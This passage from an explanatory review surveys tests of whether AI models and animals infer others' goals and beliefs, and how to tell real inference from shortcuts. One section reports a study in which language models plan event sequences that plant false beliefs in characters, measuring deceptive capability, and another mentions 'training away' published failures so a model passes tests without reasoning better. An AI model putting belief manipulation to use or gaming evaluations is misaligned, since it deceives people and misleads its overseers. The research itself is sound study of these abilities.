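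Gemma shows the opposite pattern. With the commonsense prompt, it found the goal in only one of the twenty scenarios, yet 30% of its actions were optimal. When the human said "I'll get the blue key. Can you pick up a red key?", Gemma handed over a red key without mentioning the gem. Its low score for goals may be partly due to such omissions, because a model that infers the goal but doesn't state it gets no credit. Some students similarly lost marks on their plans for omitting what the human would do next.

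### Helping without knowing the goal

An assistant can be useful without knowing the goal of the person it helps. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes an assistant designed this way. A simulated person tries to walk to a goal square but is trapped by blocks too heavy for them to move. The assistant can move the blocks, and it tries to increase the person's *empowerment* without inferring where they are going. Empowerment is measured here as the logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach from their present one.

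The researchers compared it with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's moves. Each figure in the table is the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal, with the average number of steps in the successful trials in brackets.

| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.9) |
| Infers it from two candidates, one correct | 100% (4.4) | 100% (2.6) |
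| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.5) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers it from every square | 90% (4.4) | 50% (2.3) |
| Increases empowerment | 100% (5.2) | 100% (4.8) |

The helpers that inferred the goal failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the helpers no further evidence, so they never corrected the mistake. The empowerment helper, which doesn't infer a goal, always succeeded but took longer. The success rate therefore can't show whether a helper has inferred the goal correctly. The number of steps is a better indication, at least when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

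*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the idea to harder versions of this gridworld and to the cooking game Overcooked. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that a helper that increases one person's options can reduce the options of a bystander.

The shared key in the three-gem scene creates the same difficulty, because fetching it is right for both blue and yellow. An assistant that always fetches the nearest key would do well in such a scene, and its success would reveal nothing about what it had inferred. Researchers can separate inference from planning in several ways:

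- *Ask for the goal as well as the action.* CLIPS gave the true gem an average probability of 0.74 but chose the right keys and doors 97% of the time. Much of its help therefore didn't depend on being sure of the gem.
- *Tell the assistant the goal.* Any mistakes that remain come from planning or from misreading the maze. In the centre of Du and colleagues' grid, knowing the goal saved only 0.7 steps compared with inferring it from a short, correct list.
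- *Include a helper that ignores the evidence.* *MindZero* does this with a helper that pursues a random goal, and also tracks the accuracy of the inferred goal separately from the speed-up.
- *Score the scenes in which different goals call for different keys on their own.* An assistant can't do well on these by fetching a key that suits every gem.

The second comparison is the most useful when a language model fails, because it shows whether better inference would have helped. The Tomcat study didn't include it, so the unchanged score for DeepSeek-R1's actions is only weak evidence that planning limited its performance.

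### Changing what another agent believes

An assistant that fetches a key for someone acts on that person's goal. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) instead tests whether language models can act to give someone a particular belief. The test reverses the Sally story. The model receives a list of beliefs that the characters should end up with, and must bring them about by moving people and objects between rooms, without telling anyone anything.

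In one practice example, the goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception and she is in the cafeteria. The solution is to put Olivia and the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The order matters because characters notice everything that happens in the room they are in and nothing elsewhere. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve beliefs about another character's beliefs.

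Of the 600 tasks, 440 required at least one false belief. Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story that had already produced the required beliefs and answered questions about it. To pass this version, a model had to answer every question correctly. Forty people each did fifteen tasks but did not answer the questions. The table gives the results for the false-belief tasks.

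| Participant | Created the beliefs | Answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
| People | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering the questions but could create the beliefs in only about a third of the tasks. It could evidently track who believed what in a finished story, but often couldn't plan a series of events that would produce the same beliefs. A test with only questions would have ranked it above GPT-5.

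GPT-5's success in one version was almost unrelated to its success in the other. It created the right beliefs in 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, and answered the questions correctly in 62 tasks where it failed to create the beliefs. If the two were completely unrelated, the first number would be about 81. A wrong answer about a belief was therefore poor evidence that GPT-5 couldn't create that belief. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require them to act.

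The lead over people is less certain than the table suggests. The models worked in text, while people used a visual interface with characters they could drag between rooms. The researchers chose it because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. Participants also had to pass two simple tasks first, so the 55% excludes anyone who failed either one. Newer models have replaced all six that the study tested.

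People and models did better when every required belief was true. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment because it suggests that models are better at informing others than at deceiving them. But creating false beliefs takes more planning, since the model has to hide events as well as show them, and the gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The difference therefore looks more like a limit on skill than a reluctance to deceive, and it may disappear in models that plan better.

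The same goals appeared in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. GPT-5's pass rate on false-belief tasks varied more between settings than people's did (a variance of 0.0017 versus 0.0005). This is weak evidence that the setting affected GPT-5's performance, because with 88 of these tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce a variance of about 0.0018 at its pass rate. Across all the models, however, the same tasks were significantly harder at the wedding reception than in a government building.

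The characters have no aims of their own and always go where the model sends them. The model must use what they see to predict what they will believe, but it never has to infer what they want. If a character wanted the laptop, they might go looking for it and find it in reception.

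## Telling an inference about minds from a shortcut

An observer can do well on many gem scenes by naming whichever gem the agent is heading for, which takes only a map and the agent's latest step. This rule is a shortcut because it gives right answers without representing the agent's goals or beliefs. A similar rule did well in Baker and colleagues' 2009 grid but badly in Ying and colleagues' scenes with keys and boxes, so how much a high score proves depends on the scenes.

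### Three rules in one corridor

Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor. A red gem lies in the open, four steps to the right. A blue gem is six steps to the right behind a blue door, and a yellow gem is eight steps to the left behind a yellow door. The doors guard the gems and never block the corridor itself. The blue key is three steps to the left and the yellow key two steps to the right. Here are three shortcuts an observer might use:

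- *Heading*: name any gem that the latest step brought closer.
- *Nearest gem*: name the gem closest to where the agent started.
- *Matching colour*: name any gem behind a door of the same colour as the key the agent has picked up.

| Scene | Best answer | Heading | Nearest gem | Matching colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks three steps right, past the yellow key | Red | Red or blue | Red | No answer |
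| Agent walks three steps left and takes the blue key | Blue | Yellow | Red | Blue |
| Same walk left, but the yellow gem is also behind a blue door and there is no yellow key | Blue or yellow | Yellow | Red | Blue or yellow |
| Same walk left on the original map, but each key opens the other colour of door | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Blue |

The detour to the blue key makes the heading rule wrongly predict yellow. An agent that wanted the yellow or red gem would have gone right to fetch that gem's key, so an inverse planner with a Boltzmann parameter of 1 gives blue a probability of 0.79 after the first step. Over the twelve steps to the blue gem, the heading rule predicts yellow for three, can't distinguish red from blue for seven, and predicts only blue for the last two. A test that pauses mostly near the end would overstate the rule's accuracy.

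The nearest-gem rule is right whenever the agent wants red. It is right a third of the time if the designer makes each gem the agent's goal equally often, and more often if the designer tends to choose the nearest one.

The colour rule still works when the agent takes the detour, and it correctly gives a tie when one key serves two gems. But it doesn't respond when the agent turns round and walks towards the blue gem, whereas the planner gives the blue gem 0.88 after one step in that direction. Every gem in this corridor is also the same colour as its door, so an even cruder rule that matches keys to gems would do just as well. A designer can easily prevent that by using different colours for gems and doors.

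An observer could combine the rules, using colour to make a shortlist and heading to choose from it. It would solve both scenes with ordinary keys on the left and fail only when the key rule changes. The scene with the changed rule isn't enough alone, because the heading rule happens to get it right. It takes the pair of scenes, one with the ordinary rule and one with the changed rule, to catch every observer that ignores the written rule.

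Someone could patch the shortcut again by adding information about which key opens which door. But each patch adds something a planner already has, and a rule that still worked after every change would have to compute the route to each gem. Its answers would then be hard to distinguish from those of inverse planning.

### Training on every kind of scene

Hard scenes are much less useful as a test if the observer has trained on the same kinds of scene, as Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues found in *Standoff* (2024). They turned competitive feeding, the chimpanzee test described earlier, into a gridworld benchmark. A player and a dominant opponent face five boxes. A large treat and a small one go into boxes and may then swap places, while a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent is nearer and wins any box that both choose, so the player needs to predict where the opponent will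 go.

A simple rule such as "take the large treat if the opponent didn't see it" usually works, but not always. Suppose the large treat goes into one box unseen by the opponent, the small one goes into another box in full view, and the two are then swapped unseen. The opponent knows only about the small treat and heads for the box where it saw that treat go. That box now holds the large treat, so the player should take the small one.

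The researchers generated 296 different orders of events. They trained a small convolutional LSTM, which reads the grid one moment at a time and has no part designed to represent beliefs. It chose the right box at least 97% of the time on the kinds of task used in training.

They then sorted the tasks by whether the opponent had a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each treat, and trained new networks on only some of these. One set of networks saw every task without an opponent, plus tasks in which the opponent knew where both treats were. These networks did badly when the opponent was ignorant or mistaken. The networks generally transferred well only to tasks where the same size of treat was usually the right choice. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the network tends to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

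The failure is weak evidence of an inability to reason about beliefs. In every training scene with an opponent, the opponent knew where the large treat was, so the rule "take the small treat if anyone is there" always worked. Training never rewarded attention to what the opponent had seen, whereas a chimpanzee comes to the experiment with years of experience of rivals who miss things. The 97% is equally weak evidence of reasoning about beliefs, since the researchers themselves had no reason to expect training on everything to produce general rules. A test using the gem puzzle should therefore keep a whole kind of scene out of training, such as every scene with reusable keys.

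### Reading minds or reading behaviour

Psychologists have argued about the same problem in animals for decades. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) set out the two sides in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. A *mind reader* infers a state it can't observe, such as that a rival sees the food. A *behaviour reader* applies rules to what it can observe, such as that an animal with open eyes and its body turned towards food will go for it. The two are hard to tell apart because a mind reader relies on the same eyes and posture as evidence. According to Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, sceptics call this the "logical problem" and think it undermines most of the experiments.

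It also affects Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, who chose a photograph of a key for an actor at a locked cage. Tomasello (2022) notes in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* that the chimpanzee might have relied on an association between doors and keys. An observer of the gem puzzle could rely on the same association.

Later experiments excluded such rules one at a time. In the original competitive-feeding studies, a subordinate chimpanzee preferred food that a barrier hid from its dominant rival. To test whether the subordinate was reacting to the rival's movements, the researchers gave it a head start and, in one condition, lowered the rival's door so that the subordinate couldn't see the rival when choosing. The preference remained, but it disappeared when the barrier was transparent, so the presence of a barrier was not the cue. In another study, subordinates avoided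 food if the rival had watched someone hide it, but not if a different dominant animal then replaced that rival.

Tomasello takes these results as evidence that apes understand what others see and know, though he considers it unsettled whether they understand beliefs. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses a rival explanation, "smart behaviour reading", in which chimpanzees could have learned detailed rules about what dominant animals do after facing food.

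The animal experiment closest to goal inference compared how chimpanzees reacted to a person who was unwilling to give them food and one who was unable to. The unwilling person might tease the chimpanzee with the food. The unable person moved it in much the same way, but dropped it by accident or failed to push it through a small hole. Chimpanzees were more patient with the unable person. The experimenters had matched where the food moved and where the person looked, so a rule about either would not easily explain the difference. However, the two people's behaviour must still have differed in some subtle way, or the chimpanzees could not have told them apart.

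Heyes proposed a way round this, the goggles test. An animal wears two pairs of goggles that differ on the outside only in colour. One pair is see-through and the other is opaque. It then watches someone else wearing one of them. The wearer's eyes and posture give nothing away, so the animal can know whether that person sees only by drawing on its own experience. The results so far are mixed:

- Eighteen-month-old infants who had worn a see-through trick blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than infants who had worn an ordinary one.
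- Chimpanzees preferred to steal food from under a lid that they knew was opaque from the experimenter's side, but similar masks didn't affect whether they followed a gaze.
- Dogs learned which of two tunnels contained a transparent screen, but didn't use this to judge what a person could see.

Bugnyar and colleagues removed the other animal, so the ravens had no gaze to read. Ravens first learned to look through a peephole and then take food that a person had hidden. Later, nine of them hid food while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from the next room. With the peephole open, they finished sooner and returned less often to improve their hiding places than when the peephole and window were both closed, much as they did when another raven could watch through the window. A sceptic could say that the ravens linked open peepholes with stolen food, although they had only been the ones stealing.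 As a group, they also didn't hide their food on the side that couldn't be seen through the peephole, so they may not have worked out exactly what an observer would see.

The argument for mind reading here is that it requires fewer rules. A single internal variable, such as "it can see me", connects many different cues to many different responses, including a new cue such as a peephole. Without the variable, the animal would need a separate rule for each combination of cue and response. The gem puzzle could use the same design. An AI system could learn through play that one of two similar floor tiles is slow to cross, then watch another agent walk round tiles of both kinds. If the system treated a detour round slow tiles as sensible and a detour round fast ones as evidence of some other goal, rules about ordinary detours would not explain its response.

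### Altered stories and the reply to them

The dispute over language models began with stories such as one in which Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that Sam would expect chocolate. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to the story that should have reversed this answer. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 then gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief about the bag's contents.

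| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In a version of the Sally story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself. The model seems to have learned that such stories end with someone looking in the wrong place.

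Ullman argues that one failure of this kind can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the small products, and an average score above 99% would hide this. His argument still holds, although GPT-3.5 is long obsolete.

One good reply is that the failures may have had another cause. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time and found that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. That is a gap in common sense about containers, not necessarily in reasoning about beliefs. Another good reply, from Hu and colleagues, is that people also do worse on the altered stories, though the models did worse still.

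Ullman himself co-wrote that 2025 paper, which attributes much of the disagreement to an unclear question. Reports that models have theory of mind mostly show that their answers match people's. Reports that they lack it mostly use altered stories as evidence that they don't compute the answers as people do. Models can match people's answers without computing them the same way. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and it would pass the mirror test of self-recognition. This would not show that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

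Hu and colleagues prefer to test the computation, partly because nobody can test every behaviour that theory of mind makes possible. They also warn of "training away", in which a company adds published failures to a model's training data and the model then passes those items without reasoning any better. A current model's success on the popcorn stories is therefore weak evidence that it infers mental states. New mazes are easy to generate, but a model could still learn the answers to familiar rule changes.

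*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such learning less useful. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. If both know both professions, they can choose the word most related to the two, which takes only word association. If only one copy knows the other's profession, it should choose the word related to that profession. If neither knows, both should choose the neutral word. The words stay the same, so word association alone can't work in all three cases.

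Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in the first two but struggled in the third unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most smaller models already did poorly in the second. But there were only ten scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have helped it find the intended word.

### Predicting another agent and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, object to most existing tests for a different reason. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what another agent will do, from *functional* theory of mind, adapting to that agent. They argue that we can't assume a language model that can predict a partner will use the prediction, as we assume a person will.

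The main example is rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that plays the same move for a hundred rounds. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Regret is how much less a player scores per round, on average, than the best reply would, so playing at random gives a regret of 1.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret in play | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
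| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Predicting an opponent accurately doesn't guarantee playing well, or vice versa. Llama 2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played at about chance level, while the small reasoning model played well despite predicting poorly.

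The experiment is weaker evidence about minds than the paper's title suggests. Predicting that an opponent will repeat itself takes only counting. The predictions also depended heavily on the prompt's format, since Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6% when the researchers gave it a question to answer instead of a text to continue. All the models tested are old. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough when a model only has to give people an insight and they make the decision themselves. The observer in the basic gem puzzle has the same role as that model.

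Unlike Hu and colleagues, they think it makes no practical difference whether a system contains an explicit model of the other agent, provided it adapts. That is reasonable for partners like those in the test, but knowing how the system reaches its answers would help predict whether it will keep adapting to new kinds of partner.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used opponents that require more than counting. In each round of their hide-and-seek game, both players choose one of two actions. The seeker wins if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. Some opponents are programs that form a belief about what the other player will do next, so the researchers could look up the correct belief in every round.

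Asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's strategy and likely next action before choosing raised its payoff as a hider by 9 points per fifty-round match against the most sophisticated of these opponents. The same prompt didn't clearly help it as a seeker. Yet in separate tests on recorded games, GPT-5.4's reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than always answering one half, with an average squared error of 0.027 compared with 0.013. The constant answer is hard to beat here, because its error implies that the opponents' beliefs were typically only about 0.11 from one half.

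Play can improve without accurate beliefs because a player only needs to know which action is more likely. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same choice. When the researchers supplied the opponent's correct beliefs, GPT-5.4 made the best choice in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without them. Correct beliefs also helped more than shuffled ones, so their content mattered. GPT-5.4 could evidently use a belief better than it could infer one. But a simple rule could also turn the supplied belief into a move, and the 54 decisions came from only six matches.

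Few studies separate inferences about minds from shortcuts when the other agent is a person. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) classified the main evaluations in 106 works. Forty measured whether a system achieved its objective, and only two compared a forecast with a real person's response to an action the system or experimenter had chosen. For a future test, the paper proposes two baselines, one that ignores the system's action and one that ignores the history. A forecast that can't beat both baselines may rest on a shortcut.

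### Tracking events and inferring beliefs

A model may fail a theory of mind test because it lost track of what happened. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a program track the state of the story. A language model first translates the story into a starting state and a list of actions in PDDL. The program carries out each action whose preconditions hold and records the resulting states. The language model then answers the question from that record. The table shows results for GPT-4o on questions about household activities (MMToM-QA) and about several people interacting (MuMa-ToM).

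| What GPT-4o works from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The story, reasoning step by step | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| Its own formal list of events | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| The program's record of states | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% |

On MMToM-QA, nearly all the improvement came on questions about goals, where GPT-4o rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer but no longer current, rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals and stayed at about 93% on beliefs. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because they read and track unreliably, and that the remaining gap in reasoning about beliefs is small.

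The conclusion is slightly too strong, because the program's record also includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks they have heard. In the Sally story, noticing that Sally didn't see the marble move is most of the problem, so a program that supplies this has done part of the reasoning about minds.

Some errors also remained when the record was correct. Of the 40 remaining failures the researchers inspected, 13 came from a wrong or incomplete record and 27 from faulty reasoning. In one, Karen opens a microwave, sees crisps and leaves them, and the model infers that she was looking for crisps. Kim and colleagues had found the same mistake in other models.

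In Ying and colleagues' study, a formal description of each scene helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only modestly on the gem puzzle, so the difficulty seems to lie in more than knowing the state of the scene. In the household task, carrying out the listed actions shows what has happened so far, but an observer of the gem puzzle's maze must also work out what each agent would do next.

### Finding out why an answer is wrong

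A wrong answer about a gem can come from any step between the picture and the probabilities. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list such extra demands and test each one separately. For the gem puzzle, the list might look like this:

| Possible fault | Control question | Information to supply instead |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the picture | What is on the square to the agent's left? | A correct list of walls and objects |
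| Miscounting keys | Which keys does the agent hold, and which doors are open? | The current state |
| Misunderstanding a rule | Can this key open that door, and can the agent use it again? | A list of what each key can still open |
| Weak planning | How many moves does each gem take from here? | The number of moves to each gem before and after the step |
| Weighing evidence badly | How likely is this step if the agent wants red? | The probability of the step under each goal |

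The control questions should be asked in a separate conversation, because a question about keys may remind the observer that keys matter. Lonardo and colleagues used a similar check on their dogs. Before the main test, each dog had to show that it remembered which tunnel it could see through, and the researchers excluded the five that never looked through the transparent screen. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to explain the dogs' later failure.

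A correct answer to a control question doesn't prove that the observer used the information in the main task. Okcu and colleagues described a model that reported a wall correctly and still walked into it. Supplying the information is a stronger test. Researchers can add one item at a time, from the top of the table down, until the answer about the gem is correct. If a correct list of objects is enough, the observer had probably misread the picture. If the observer needs the number of moves to each gem, the fault was probably in planning. By then the researchers have done much of the inference themselves, and a correct answer shows only that the observer can weigh the evidence.

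A wrong answer may also come from faulty evidence. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) gives a simulated character a hidden motive, so the right answer is known. But the AI assistant learns about the character only from another simulated agent's account, which could be one-sided. Giving the assistant the full record of events would show whether a one-sided account caused the error.

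Correct answers need controls too. One control shows the same walk to the blue key but tells the observer that dice chose every move. The walk is no longer evidence of a goal, so the probabilities should stay at one third each. An observer that still names blue has probably learned where such walks lead without inferring why an agent would make them. An observer that answers one third might just be reacting to the word "dice", so the test also needs scenes in which dice chose only the starting square and the agent chose the moves.
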